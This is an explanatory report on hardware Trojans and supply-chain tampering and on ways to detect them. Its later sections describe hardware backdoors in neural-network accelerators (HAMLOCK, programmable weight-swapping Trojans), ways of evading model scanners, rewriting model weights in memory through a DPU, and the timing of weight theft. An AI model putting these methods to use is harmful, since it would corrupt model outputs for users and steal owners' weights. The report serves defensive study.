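In May 2012 two British researchers, Skorobogatov and Woods, appeared to have found malicious circuitry in a real product. Their paper, *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, reported a backdoor in the ProASIC3, a military-grade FPGA from the American company Actel, which by then belonged to Microsemi. The backdoor was in the silicon, not in firmware, among extra functions of the chip's JTAG connection, a standard interface for testing and programming chips. It gave access to the chip's configuration, which describes the circuits the customer has loaded.

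A draft of the paper became public by accident on 28 May, and many readers took it as proof that China had sabotaged American military hardware. The researchers' own statement, reproduced in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012), encouraged this reading. It described an American military chip made in China with a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer", and said that the researchers had extracted the key that opened it. They later insisted, on the University of Cambridge's *Research project* page, that they had never accused China of putting a backdoor in Actel's chips. "The manufacturer" could also mean Actel itself, in which case the backdoor would be the designer's own rather than a Trojan added by a factory.

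Skorobogatov's *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* says that Microsemi published a response on 31 May and that the researchers answered it the same day. The competing explanation was that the researchers had found an undocumented test function. Chip makers need deep access to their products to test them at the factory and investigate failures. They have good reason to protect that access with a key and leave it out of the public manual, since attackers could misuse it.

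Examining the circuit can't establish whether it is a test function or a deliberate backdoor, because the two may be built in exactly the same way. Both let someone with a secret key do things that other users can't. Evidence of intent would have to come from sources such as design documents, messages between engineers, or records of who had the key. The circuit's location among the test functions fits the innocent explanation, but a designer might well put a backdoor there to disguise it.

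The laboratory Trojans also resemble legitimate engineering. King and colleagues compared their shadow mode to a mode in Intel processors that runs code hidden from the operating system, and they built part of it from the processor's ordinary debugging circuits. Becker's team used nearly the same doping method that companies sell as protection against copying. An inspector with no background information might reasonably mistake either one for a normal feature.

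A test function with a key that outsiders can extract is a security flaw for the chip's owner, even if its designers meant no harm. The Actel case is good evidence that a commercial chip can contain a powerful means of access that its buyers don't know about, but not that anyone planted it to spy or sabotage.

### Has a chip factory ever inserted a Trojan?

As of 2026, no Trojan inserted by a chip factory appears to have been publicly confirmed. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2013 that there were no reports of hardware Trojans in practice. A2 showed only that such a Trojan can work, because Yang's team deliberately ordered its malicious chip from the factory. Communications of the ACM nevertheless wrote after A2 was published that the danger had been theoretical until then.

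The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence against Trojans than against implants. An owner who opens a server can see an extra part on the board, but finding a Trojan means examining the transistors inside the chip's package, which few people can do. Suppose the chance of someone discovering and publicising a Trojan is 1 in 10 million per server per year, a thousandth of the figure assumed earlier for implants. Even if 100,000 servers contained the Trojan, the chance of a public discovery within eight years would be only about 8 per cent.

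## How can tampered hardware be found?

Inspectors look for tampering by comparing a device with a reference, such as a drawing, a trusted sample, or a written rule about how the device should behave. Photographs and firmware checks are cheap enough to use on every server, but they don't examine the circuits inside a chip. The methods that do are slower, and the most revealing one destroys the chip. In public tests, researchers have found most of the changes they or their colleagues planted, though usually in boards and chips much simpler than those in an AI server.

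### Photographs and X-rays of circuit boards

Camera systems in board factories photograph each finished board and compare the picture with the design or with a picture of a trusted board. X-ray machines do the same for things a camera can't see, such as copper tracks in the board's inner layers and parts hidden in a connector or under another component. Both methods leave the board unharmed and are suited to looking for an added part like the chip Bloomberg described.

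A camera can't detect a replacement part that looks like the original. Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2022) point out in *PDNPulse* that an attacker can also remove a chip's markings or hide the chip under a metal shield, and that a board inside a finished product is hard to photograph. An X-ray may expose a look-alike part, but neither photographs nor X-rays reveal altered firmware or a few changed transistors inside a genuine chip.

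Manufacturers also switch between equivalent parts from different suppliers, so two genuine boards of the same model may not look alike. An inspector has to decide which differences matter and where to look for them. The technician who missed the bugs in the Moscow embassy's typewriters in 1978 had X-rayed the wrong parts.

### Comparing firmware with a clean copy

An inspector can check firmware by reading the contents of a flash chip and comparing their hash with that of the manufacturer's official version. The check takes minutes, leaves the server intact, and can cover thousands of machines over a network.

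Whether a firmware check finds tampering depends on how the inspector reads the firmware. If the inspector gets a copy of the firmware from the baseboard management controller (BMC) that runs it, malicious firmware can return a clean copy. Connecting an external reader directly to the flash chip avoids this, but misses an implant on the wire between the flash chip and the BMC, like the one Hudson presented in *Modchips of the State*. To find that kind of implant, the inspector would have to record the data that reaches the BMC during start-up and compare it with the official firmware.

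The settings area, where Hudson's implant inserted its script, is another gap because no single hash can cover it. The inspector also needs a clean copy of the firmware for each model and version of network card, drive and accelerator.

### Electrical measurements of boards

Every part connected to a board's power supply slightly changes the board's impedance, which is its resistance to alternating current at a given frequency. According to *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023), each component affects the impedance at particular frequencies, so an added component can show up as a change in the measured curve of impedance against frequency.

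PDNPulse, which Zhu and colleagues developed, measures impedance at 1,024 frequencies between 300 kilohertz and 3 gigahertz while the board is switched off. The inspector touches the power wiring with probes that cost about $20 each and connect to a much more expensive laboratory instrument. The measurements give one curve for each point and one for each pair of points, so *n* points give *n*(*n* + 1)/2 curves, or 15 curves for five points.

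Software then uses the Fréchet distance to measure how far the suspect board's curves are from those of genuine boards. If a person walks along one curve and a dog along the other, and neither may turn back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end. Genuine boards also differ a little from each other, so the software calculates the average distance *μ* between pairs of genuine boards and the standard deviation *σ*, and raises an alarm when a board's distance exceeds a limit such as *μ* + 3*σ*.

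The team first tested four copies of a simple board with Trojans that could be switched on and off. One Trojan was a small microcontroller of a type already used in an attack on a firewall, and it produced a visible dip in the curve at 30 megahertz. Another was a 1-ohm resistor that would let a spy measure a chip's power use. It raised the impedance at low frequencies from 0.2 to 1.2 ohms.

The team then made ten Arduino Due boards, a common hobbyist design with more than 50 components, and hid three Trojans in each of five of them. PDNPulse identified all five altered boards and raised no false alarms. It also distinguished genuine processor boards from boards whose main chip the team had replaced with a recycled one.

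These perfect scores come from very few boards. A method that wrongly flagged 45 per cent of genuine boards would still clear five genuine boards in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.55⁵), so the test is too small to estimate how many false alarms a data centre would get. The largest boards described had six layers and hundreds of components, and a server motherboard is more complex. Power regulators also isolate sections of a board when it is off, so an inspector has to measure several sections to avoid blind spots.

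Zhu and colleagues don't claim that their method detects Trojans inside chips. The method doesn't identify what caused a difference or whether it was deliberate. It works best on implants that connect to the board's power supply, as most do. Hudson's prototype drew its power from a data wire, so it might be harder to detect this way.

### Power and timing fingerprints of chips

Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) proposed a way to check a whole batch of chips while destroying only a few. Inspectors measure the power use, temperature or radio emissions of a small group of chips running the same task, then take those chips apart to confirm that they match the design. If they do, their measurements become a fingerprint for the batch, and the inspectors compare every other chip with it statistically.

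The difficulty is that no two chips are identical, even when they come from the same factory on the same day. A measurement *m* has four parts:

*m* = *e* + *v* + *ε* + *t*

Here *e* is the value expected from the design, *v* is this chip's natural variation, *ε* is measurement error, and *t* is the effect of a Trojan, if there is one. Averaging *N* measurements shrinks the error by a factor of √*N*, but it doesn't reduce *v*, because the variation is built into the chip.

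Suppose the standard deviation of power use among clean chips is 5 per cent. The smaller Trojan that King's team built added 0.05 per cent to the processor's gates. If it raised power use by the same proportion, the change would be a hundredth of a standard deviation, far too small to notice in the total. Inspectors therefore look at how power use changes over time. Natural variation tends to raise or lower the whole curve, whereas a Trojan draws current at particular moments. They can also measure different regions of the chip separately, which makes a small Trojan easier to detect because each measurement includes less ordinary circuitry.

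Timing measurements use the same principle. An extra gate or wire slightly slows the signals passing through it, and the inspector compares these delays with those of trusted chips. Both approaches have trouble with a Trojan that does almost nothing before it is triggered, such as the one in A2, whose analogue trigger is a single cell. Becker's team altered a random-number generator without adding any gates.

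### Electron-microscope images compared with the design

In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues ran the most thorough public test of chip inspection, reported in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. They split into a red team, which changed the layouts of four chips, and a blue team, which searched for the changes without knowing what or where they were. The chips came from progressively finer manufacturing processes, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres.

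*Detecting manipulations in microchips*, from Ruhr University Bochum, explains that Moos already had the finished chips and their design files from his doctoral research, so he changed the files rather than the chips. Working cells are ready-made groups of transistors that perform simple operations, and filler cells occupy the empty space between them. If Moos replaced a working cell in the file with filler, for example, the real cell looked like an addition to the chip. The red team made ten such changes to the files for each chip, at random positions, for a total of 40 among 3,410,580 cells.

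The blue team milled and etched away the silicon on the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope. It joined thousands of pictures, aligned them with the design file, and cut out an image of every cell. To find added cells, the software searched the filler for vias, the small metal connections between layers, which appear as bright dots. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with another that had the same label in the design.

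| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time | about 34 hours | about 23 hours | about 53 hours | about 36 hours |
| Analysis time | about 2 hours | about 3 hours | about 5 hours | about 4 hours |

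The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The software raised 517 false alarms. On the 28-nanometre chip, it flagged 367 cells, of which seven had been changed, but a person can check 367 pictures far more easily than 1.5 million. These figures come from the team's presentation, which in one place reverses the numbers of added and replaced cells.

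Dust and debris affected 161 cells. According to Ruhr University Bochum, one hair or speck could hide a whole row on the smallest chip. The researchers expected a clean room and a more specialised microscope to improve the results. Walendy, e7p and Becker note in *Unlocking Hardware Security* that the imaging needs advanced laboratory equipment but the analysis runs on ordinary computers. The team published its images and software so that others could try to find the missed changes.

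In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reduced each cell to a map of its vias and averaged 50 examples of each type to remove dirt and noise. They scored the similarity of two cell types by dividing the number of matching vias by the total number in both. If 12 of 16 vias match, the score is 0.75, and identical patterns score 1. This method found all the original changes, including the three that the blue team had missed. It raised fewer false alarms on three of the chips but more on the 65-nanometre one, where bright spots in the images resembled vias.

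But some cells with different functions have identical via patterns. The researchers found five such pairs in the 28-nanometre chip's cell library, one each in the 40- and 90-nanometre libraries, and none in the 65-nanometre one. Most were opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it. The red team had picked its changes at random, but a skilled attacker could choose these "invisible inversions" deliberately. Sharper images of the same layer wouldn't help, because the vias are in the same places in both cells.

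Dorschel and colleagues designed a Trojan for Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two buffers and inverters in a 28-nanometre version, or three other cells in a 65-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as if it had full control of the machine. The team didn't manufacture either version. A routine test might expose this Trojan, since a program that tried something forbidden would succeed. A Trojan that stayed dormant until triggered would need more swaps.

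The defence has little effect on a chip's size or speed if designers act early. When the team barred nine cell types from the 28-nanometre design, the chip's area grew by 0.013 per cent and its timing worsened by 0.047 per cent. An attacker could still add the barred cells, but could no longer put them in place of cells that look identical.

Changed doping is a separate problem because it doesn't move the vias. The imaging methods Sugawara's team used can reveal it, but Dorschel and colleagues expect them to be costly and difficult to use across a whole chip.

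Large AI chips would take a long time to photograph. The blue team photographed 0.962 square millimetres of the 28-nanometre chip. A large accelerator covers about 800 square millimetres, so a single microscope working at the same speed would need more than three years. Accelerators also have much finer features than the 28-nanometre chip, and Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become harder to tell apart as they shrink. Inspectors could save time by using faster microscopes, running several at once, or examining only the most sensitive parts of a chip.

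A chip can't go back into service after this treatment. X-rays can produce detailed images without destroying the chip, but the sharpest images so far have required a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that fills a large building. Infrared light can also pass through silicon, though it shows less detail.

### Simulation and proof on design files

Engineers can look for Trojans before a chip is made by examining its design file. In simulation, they feed test inputs to a software model of the circuit and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Simulation misses a Trojan if none of the test inputs trigger it. In formal verification, engineers write a rule, such as "the secret key never affects the status light", and software tries to prove that no input can break it. A successful proof covers even triggers the engineers haven't thought of, but only for the rules they wrote. Neither method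 can find a change that a factory makes later.

Formal verification also becomes much harder as a circuit grows. Engineers often use a bounded version, which checks every input for a limited number of steps. A time bomb set to go off after a billion steps would pass a check that stops at a hundred.

*VeriChat* (Saha, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) combined these methods with a language model. The tool, developed at the University of Florida, answers engineers' questions using a library of 28,221 documents on hardware security and can run checking software on a design file. The team demonstrated it on a small part of an encryption circuit containing a Trojan. The Trojan activates when it receives three particular bytes in a row, which would happen by chance about once in 16.8 million tries. It then leaks a secret key one bit at a time through a status light.

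VeriChat checked the file in four stages. It first found that the syntax was correct, as expected, since a Trojan is valid code. It then counted the circuit's memory elements and found seven that an ordinary version wouldn't need. Next, it wrote a simulation that tried random values, then one close to the trigger, then the exact trigger, and the key leaked out over eight steps. Finally, it wrote a formal rule against the leak, and the checking software reported a way to break the rule. The first two attempts at a rule were unsuitable, and the language model used the error messages to correct them.

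The same people built the Trojan and searched for it, a limitation that Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* points out. They also made it easy to find, since the suspicious memory elements had names such as *trojan_armed* and the trigger bytes were visible in the code. The published rule covers only the moments after those bytes arrive, so the proof confirmed a leak that VeriChat had already found. A malicious supplier would choose innocent-looking names and spread the trigger across the design.

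VeriChat's headline score of 87.73 per cent is the share of factual claims in its answers to 40 questions that a human expert judged correct, not a detection rate. About one claim in eight was wrong, so an engineer would still need to check its advice. The demonstration is good evidence that a language model can operate the tools and interpret their results, but it used only one planted Trojan, so it doesn't show how many unknown ones VeriChat would find.

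### Machine learning and checks during manufacture

A 2025 contest at ICCAD, a conference on chip-design software, asked teams to find Trojans in netlists, which list a circuit's gates and the connections between them. The contest encouraged machine learning on labelled examples. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) describes LoRD, a program that got better results with fixed rules and no training data. LoRD looks for the recognisable patterns of gates that Trojans written into a design's source code leave after software converts the code into a netlist.

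LoRD scored an average of 2.957 out of 3 on the contest designs that contained Trojans, ahead of a machine-learning system and the top five teams. That is an excellent result for known styles of Trojan, but an attacker who had read LoRD's rules could try to write a Trojan that doesn't fit them. The score also doesn't measure how often LoRD would wrongly flag a clean design.

Factories can also look for tampering while they make the chips. *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026) summarises a NIST event in January 2026 at which Effendi Leobandung of IBM described a method that uses data the factory collects during production. The method doesn't destroy the chip, so in principle a factory could use it on every chip. This would help an honest factory catch a rogue employee or a tampered design file. It would be less useful to a buyer who distrusts the factory,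 because the factory supplies the data.

### The problem of the trusted reference

A comparison can reveal only differences from the reference, so a tampered device will pass if an attacker has altered the reference too. Inspectors call a fully trusted reference a "golden" sample or model, and getting one is often harder than making the comparison.

A buyer can ask the manufacturer for a golden sample, as Zhu and colleagues suggest for boards. This works against tampering during shipping or resale, but not against a factory that altered every board, because the sample would have the same implant. The buyer could instead take one board apart and check it fully before using it as the reference. Agrawal's method does this for chips, and its reliability depends on how well the inspectors examine the chips they destroy.

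The original design file is a better reference when the suspected tampering happened at the factory. Puschner's team assumed that the design was clean. If a rogue engineer or a supplier of circuit blocks had put a Trojan in the file, the chip would have matched the file and the check would have missed the Trojan. Most buyers can't compare a chip with its design file, because chip designers rarely give customers the layout.

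Inspectors can also compare parts of the suspect device with each other. The blue team compared each cell with another of the same type on the same chip. Dorschel and colleagues took a majority vote among many cells of the same type, so a few altered cells couldn't distort the result. The vote would fail only if the attacker had altered most cells of one type, which would probably stop the chip from working.

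Other researchers are trying to detect Trojans without a reference chip. *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection*, a 2026 paper, applies this approach to the radio emissions of chips with always-on Trojans. LoRD doesn't need a reference chip either. These methods rely instead on an assumption about what Trojans look like, so they may miss one that looks different.

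Checking hardware against a written rule doesn't depend on any sample. If an engineer proves that a key can't reach an output, the result holds even if the supplier is dishonest. But the engineer has to trust the checking software and know which rules matter. In the disputed Actel case, the powerful access function was apparently part of the official design, so only someone who questioned whether it should exist would have objected.

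### How many devices to check

Few buyers can inspect everything, so they check a sample. Suppose that a test is perfect, meaning that it always recognises an altered board and never accuses a clean one. If a fraction *p* of the boards are altered and an inspector checks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the boards are altered, checking 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only 5 boards in 100,000 are altered, checking 1,000 gives about a 5 per cent chance, and reaching 95 per cent would require checking about 45,000.

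If a fraction *p* of boards has been altered, an inspector needs to check about 3/*p* randomly chosen boards to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered board, as long as the sample is a small part of the total. Halving the share of altered boards therefore doubles the number of boards to check. An attacker who can control where the altered boards go can alter fewer of them and still reach the intended victims.

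Real tests miss some altered boards. If a test detects only half of them, the inspector needs about 600 checks instead of 300 in the 1 per cent case. If it can't detect the change at all, as with an invisible inversion, checking more boards doesn't help.

False alarms become a burden when tampering is rare. Suppose that 5 out of 100,000 boards have been altered, and an inspector checks every board with a test that wrongly flags 1 clean board in 1,000. If the test catches all 5 altered boards, it will also flag about 100 clean ones, and someone will have to examine all of them more closely.

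Sampling is weaker still when the test destroys the item. Suppose one of a buyer's 20 chips has been altered. Testing five, and destroying them in the process, gives a 25 per cent chance of finding it. Otherwise the altered chip goes into service with the other 14, and the five clean results are no direct evidence about it.

### Which attacks inspection deters

Inspection is most likely to deter an attacker who wants to put the same visible implant in a large share of a manufacturer's boards. Ten buyers who each check 30 boards have the same combined chance of finding it as one buyer who checks 300, and if one of them published a discovery, the others would know what to look for. The same applies to a factory that adds cells to every chip of a model, since one well-examined chip could expose the whole operation, as long as the inspectors have a clean design file.

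Sampling at the factory does little against interdiction, because the attacker alters the servers after they leave. A buyer can still catch simple changes by checking firmware hashes and photographs of every machine on arrival, but examining every machine with an electron microscope is unrealistic. An attacker who expects those checks could hide the change inside a chip. This requires much more skill and access, but a spy agency with one valuable target might accept that.

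Inspection hardly deters a designer who builds a backdoor into the official product, because the product will match the reference it is checked against. Inspection also offers less protection when the attacker needs secrecy only for a short time. Hezbollah scanned its pagers and found nothing, and nobody recognised the explosive until after Mossad had detonated it.

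## What could tampered hardware do to an AI model?

Someone who controls part of an AI server could change a model's answers, copy its weights or spoil its training. Researchers have repeatedly changed models' answers in laboratories, but they have published much less about copying weights or spoiling training through tampered hardware. Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed any of these attacks outside the laboratory.

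### A Trojan that recognises one picture

Most of the experiments use image classifiers, which are models that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. They are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function. For a whole layer *l*,

*H*ₗ = *f*(*W*ₗ*H*ₗ₋₁)

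Here *H*ₗ is the list of the layer's outputs, called activations, *W*ₗ is its weights and *f* is the function. The last layer scores each class, and the highest-scoring class is the answer. An attacker who changes a few activations can therefore change the answer without altering the picture or the weights.

Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, described what they believed was the first hardware Trojan aimed at a neural network. In their scenario, the attacker works in the supply chain of a chip with a finished model built into it. The attacker picks one picture, runs it through the model and records the activations that reach a chosen layer. An algorithm then finds a small set of neurons whose outputs can be changed to make the model give a wrong answer. When the chip's trigger circuit detects the recorded activations, the payload changes those neurons'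 outputs.

They tested the method on two seven-layer networks. One recognised handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) with more than 99 per cent accuracy, and the other recognised ten kinds of object in small colour photos (CIFAR-10) with more than 80 per cent accuracy. The attack succeeded in 95 to 100 per cent of trials, depending on the layer and the settings, and did not change the networks' answers to any of the ordinary test pictures. In the easiest case, the Trojan had to change only about 2 of the 5,880 neurons in a layer of the digit classifier, but in one layer of the photo classifier it had to change more than 200.

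Clements and Lao calculated these effects in software. They sketched possible circuits but did not build one or measure its size, and a circuit that recognises a long list of activations could be fairly large. Their Trojan also responds to only one picture, which would be hard to present exactly to a camera in the street.

### Thirty swapped weights

A data-centre accelerator runs whatever model its owner loads, and that model may not exist when the factory makes the chip. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with a programmable Trojan, a circuit that the attacker adds during design or manufacture and that does nothing at first. Later, someone obtains a copy of the model, works out which weights to change and loads the replacements into the Trojan.

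The team added its Trojan to a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx and ran it on an FPGA. The target was VGG-16, a well-known type of image classifier, which the team had trained to recognise German traffic signs. The aim was to make it read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign whenever a certain pattern covered 6.25 per cent of the picture. The Trojan has little memory, so the team looked for the smallest change that would work:

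minimise ‖*δ*‖₀ such that *f*(*x*; *θ* + *δ*) = stop and *f*(*x* + *T*; *θ* + *δ*) = right of way

Here *θ* is the original weights, *δ* is the change to them, *x* is a picture of a stop sign, *T* is the pattern, and ‖*δ*‖₀ is the number of weights that change. The team didn't need the model's training data. It used 30 photographs of stop signs it had taken in its own city.

Rounding complicated the attack. To save memory, accelerators often store each weight as an 8-bit number, which allows 256 evenly spaced values between the smallest weight and the largest. If the weights run from −1 to 1, these values are about 0.008 apart (2/255). If the attacker then raises one weight to 3, the gap doubles to about 0.016 (4/255), and almost every other weight gets a different 8-bit value. When the team minimised only the number of changes, it found a backdoor with 2 changed weights, but 43,739 weights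 differed after rounding. When it penalised the total size of the changes instead, 7 changed weights were enough, and rounding altered no others.

The backdoor was weaker on the actual device, so the team replaced more weights. With 30 weights replaced, the model misread 78.15 per cent of the stop signs that carried the pattern. Replacing more raised this only to about 83 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at about 94 per cent, the same as a clean model's after rounding. The Trojan made the accelerator's circuit 0.24 per cent larger and did not slow it down.

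The accelerator can't hold the whole model, so it fetches the weights from memory in portions. The Trojan checks each portion's address against a short list. When an address matches, the Trojan replaces the affected weights with its own data as they enter the accelerator.

In their demonstration, Warnecke and colleagues loaded the malicious weights by reprogramming the FPGA. A chip with fixed circuits can't be reprogrammed, so a Trojan in one would need its own hidden way to receive the weights, which the demonstration didn't include. The attacker would also need access twice, once to the chip's design or production and again to the model and the machine that runs it. The team thought this was realistic for states and multinational corporations.

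### A backdoor split between the model and the chip

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between the model and the chip. The attacker alters one to three neurons so that they respond unusually strongly when a small pattern appears in the image. The model itself still gives the right answer, but a Trojan in the chip monitors those neurons and changes the answer when all of them respond strongly.

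The simplest version uses one neuron in the first layer, with the activation

*a* = *σ*(*w* · *x* + *b*)

where *x* is the picture's pixels, *w* is the neuron's weights, *b* is a constant and *σ* is the neuron's function. The attacker sets *w* to zero everywhere except in a square of 3 by 3 pixels, so that the rest of the picture has no effect. The attacker then matches the remaining weights to the pattern, which makes *w* · *x* large when the pattern is present, and adjusts *b* so that ordinary pictures stay below a threshold. With a threshold of zero, the trigger circuit has to read only one bit, the one that records whether a number is negative. The payload then raises the score of the attacker's chosen class above all the others.

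A defender might inspect the first layer closely, so the team also designed a version that uses three neurons in randomly chosen layers. Its trigger circuit compares the exponent of each neuron's activation, which gives the number's rough size, with a preset limit. The Trojan acts only if all three exponents exceed their limits.

The team tested three types of model on MNIST, CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet, a collection of larger photos in 1,000 classes. The one-neuron version changed the answer for every picture with the pattern, and the three-neuron version did so for 93 to 100 per cent of them. Accuracy on pictures without the pattern fell by at most 2.8 percentage points, from 71.6 to 68.8 per cent in one ImageNet model. The team did not have a chip made, but used design software to estimate that the added circuits would cover 71 to 100 square micrometres on a 45-nanometre chip,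 at most 0.1 per cent of the accelerator's area.

| Study | Models and data | Success rate | Loss of normal accuracy | Added circuit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clements and Lao | Two seven-layer networks; digits and small photos | 95–100% | None on the test pictures | Not measured | Software |
| Warnecke and colleagues | VGG-16; traffic signs | 78.15% with 30 weights | Almost none beyond the effect of rounding | 0.24% | FPGA |
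| Amgain and colleagues | LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18; digits, small photos, traffic signs and ImageNet | 93–100% | Up to 2.8 points | Up to 0.1% | Circuit design, no chip |

A circuit can also combine or delay triggers. In one test of HAMLOCK, either of two patterns alone had no effect, but both together changed the model's answer every time. The HAMLOCK paper suggests that a counter could keep a Trojan in a self-driving car inactive until the car had covered a certain distance, so the failure would look like wear.

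### What a check of the model file misses

An owner can check a model file by comparing its hash with a trusted one, scanning the weights for signs of a backdoor, or running the model on a clean computer. None of these checks would reveal the attack Warnecke's team built, because the file is genuine and the wrong weights exist only inside the accelerator. They also wouldn't reveal the Trojan Clements and Lao described, which changes activations but not weights.

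HAMLOCK does change the model, so an owner who had a clean copy and could read the weights back from the finished device could detect the change by comparing hashes. Amgain and colleagues describe two situations in which this fails. In the first, the owner downloaded a model that the attacker had already altered, and so has no clean copy. In the second, the owner trained a clean model and gave it to a dishonest manufacturer, which altered the weights while putting them on a chip that nobody else can read.

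Scanning the weights doesn't help either. Neural Cleanse, a widely used scanner, searches for a small pattern that makes a model give wrong answers. Without the chip, the HAMLOCK model gives the attacker's answer to at most 0.6 per cent of pictures with the pattern, so the scanner finds nothing. Two other tools, which look for suspicious pictures, caught 81 to 100 per cent of the pictures in an ordinary backdoor attack with a similar square, but did no better than guessing against HAMLOCK. Retraining didn't remove the backdoor, because the model was already answering pictures with the pattern correctly and there was no error to correct.

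The owner could instead compare the accelerator's answers with those of the same model running on other hardware, as Warnecke and colleagues suggest. The answers would differ only if one of the test pictures contained the trigger. Repeating every real request on independent hardware would catch the attack when it happened, but would roughly double the cost of computing.

Amgain and colleagues also say their Trojan is practically impossible to detect in the chip, but they did not test any hardware inspection methods. Using an electron microscope, Puschner's team found every added cell on chips of a similar generation, so the same method might well reveal these circuits if the owner had a clean design file.

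### Rewriting a language model in memory

On 29 October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium published an attack on AI models running on an NVIDIA computing platform. The intruder takes control of the server's own components and attacks the model through them, without adding a chip or changing a circuit.

According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, researchers remotely altered a model's weights and greatly increased the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports that compromising any one of several hardware components could let an attacker do this. "Poisoning" usually means corrupting the data a model learns from, but these researchers altered models that were already trained.

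The attacker generally starts from a network that can reach the server's data processing unit (DPU) or baseboard management controller (BMC). One way to get in is to exploit the flaws Moore found in several makers' BMCs. An attacker who controls the DPU can use direct memory access to read and change the code and data in the server's memory, including those that determine the model's behaviour. Eclypsium said the attack takes less than a minute and that the model's user notices nothing.

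The attack also requires certain security settings to be switched off. NVIDIA told CNN that strong memory access protections can block it, and that its review "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of". One such protection is the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), but owners don't always use it. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes a different attack that also needs the IOMMU to be off, and notes that this is the default in the start-up settings. Operators can therefore prevent this kind of attack, but they may have to change the default settings to do so.

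Eclypsium sells products that protect AI infrastructure, so it benefits when customers worry about such attacks, but its findings have some outside support. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), a post on Eclypsium's site, describes NVIDIA as a partner in the demonstration. CNN asked two independent specialists to review the findings, and both found them credible. One of them, FitzPatrick, said the attacks were basically the same as any others that use direct memory access, which supports both the result and NVIDIA's point that the method was not new.

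Lyakhov, another Eclypsium researcher, showed how an intruder might take over the DPU in a 2026 conference talk, *bootkit in front of a bootkit*. He got past the start-up checks on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU and installed malicious software that runs before its operating system. He then used the DPU to attack the memory of the server it was supposed to protect. Someone who intercepted a server during shipping might install the same kind of software before the owner first switched it on.

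Once an attacker can write to memory, changing a specific answer doesn't require retraining the model. Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), in *Hands Off*, used a malicious software module to rewrite weights in a GPU's memory and corrupt a model's answers. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing, changes a table of weights *W* as follows:

*W*′ = *W* + *uv*ᵀ

where *u* is a column of numbers and *v*ᵀ is a row. If the table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the edit can change all 100 million weights, but the attacker has to supply only the 20,000 numbers in *u* and *v*. At two bytes each, they take up 40 kilobytes. Stojaczyk and Tinoco work for Stealthium, which sells a tool for detecting such changes. They argue that security software that watches only the central processor misses them.

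Neither attack has to touch the model file on disk, so checking that file would again find nothing. But changes to the weights in memory are easier to find than a Trojan's changes, because a trusted program could compare those weights with the file. Reloading the model would also restore the correct weights, until the attacker changed them again.

### How long it would take to steal the weights

The main difficulty in stealing a model through tampered hardware is getting the data out unnoticed. RAND, an American research institute, examined how to protect model weights from a range of attackers and argued that if AI systems rapidly become more capable, adequate protection will require investment to start immediately.

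The time needed to send *N* bytes at *r* bits per second is

*t* = 8*N*/*r*

A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up 8 × 10¹² bits. A hidden channel, meaning a connection the owner doesn't know about, might carry 1 megabit per second. Stealing the weights at that rate would take about 93 days. At 10 kilobits per second it would take about 25 years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

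The hardware could send data much faster. A 100-gigabit-per-second network card could send the whole model in 80 seconds. But even 1 megabit per second adds up to 10.8 gigabytes a day, which the owner may notice. A tampered DPU would be well placed for the theft because it can read the weights when the server loads them from storage, and it already has a network connection. An interposer on a memory module could also copy data, but would need a separate way to send it out.

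An attacker could steal the weights faster by using several servers that run copies of the same model. If 100 implants each sent a different hundredth of the weights at 1 megabit per second, the theft would take about 22 hours instead of 93 days. The total amount of data sent would be the same, though, and there would be 100 implants for the owner to find instead of one.

Smaller secrets would be much quicker to steal. The sizes in this table are examples:

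| What the attacker steals | Size | Time at 10 kilobits per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 32 bytes | 0.03 seconds | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| A password or access token | 100 bytes | 0.08 seconds | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| A long conversation with the model | 60 kilobytes | 48 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| The program code for a training run | 10 megabytes | 2.2 hours | 80 seconds |
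| A trillion one-byte weights | 1 terabyte | 25 years | 93 days |

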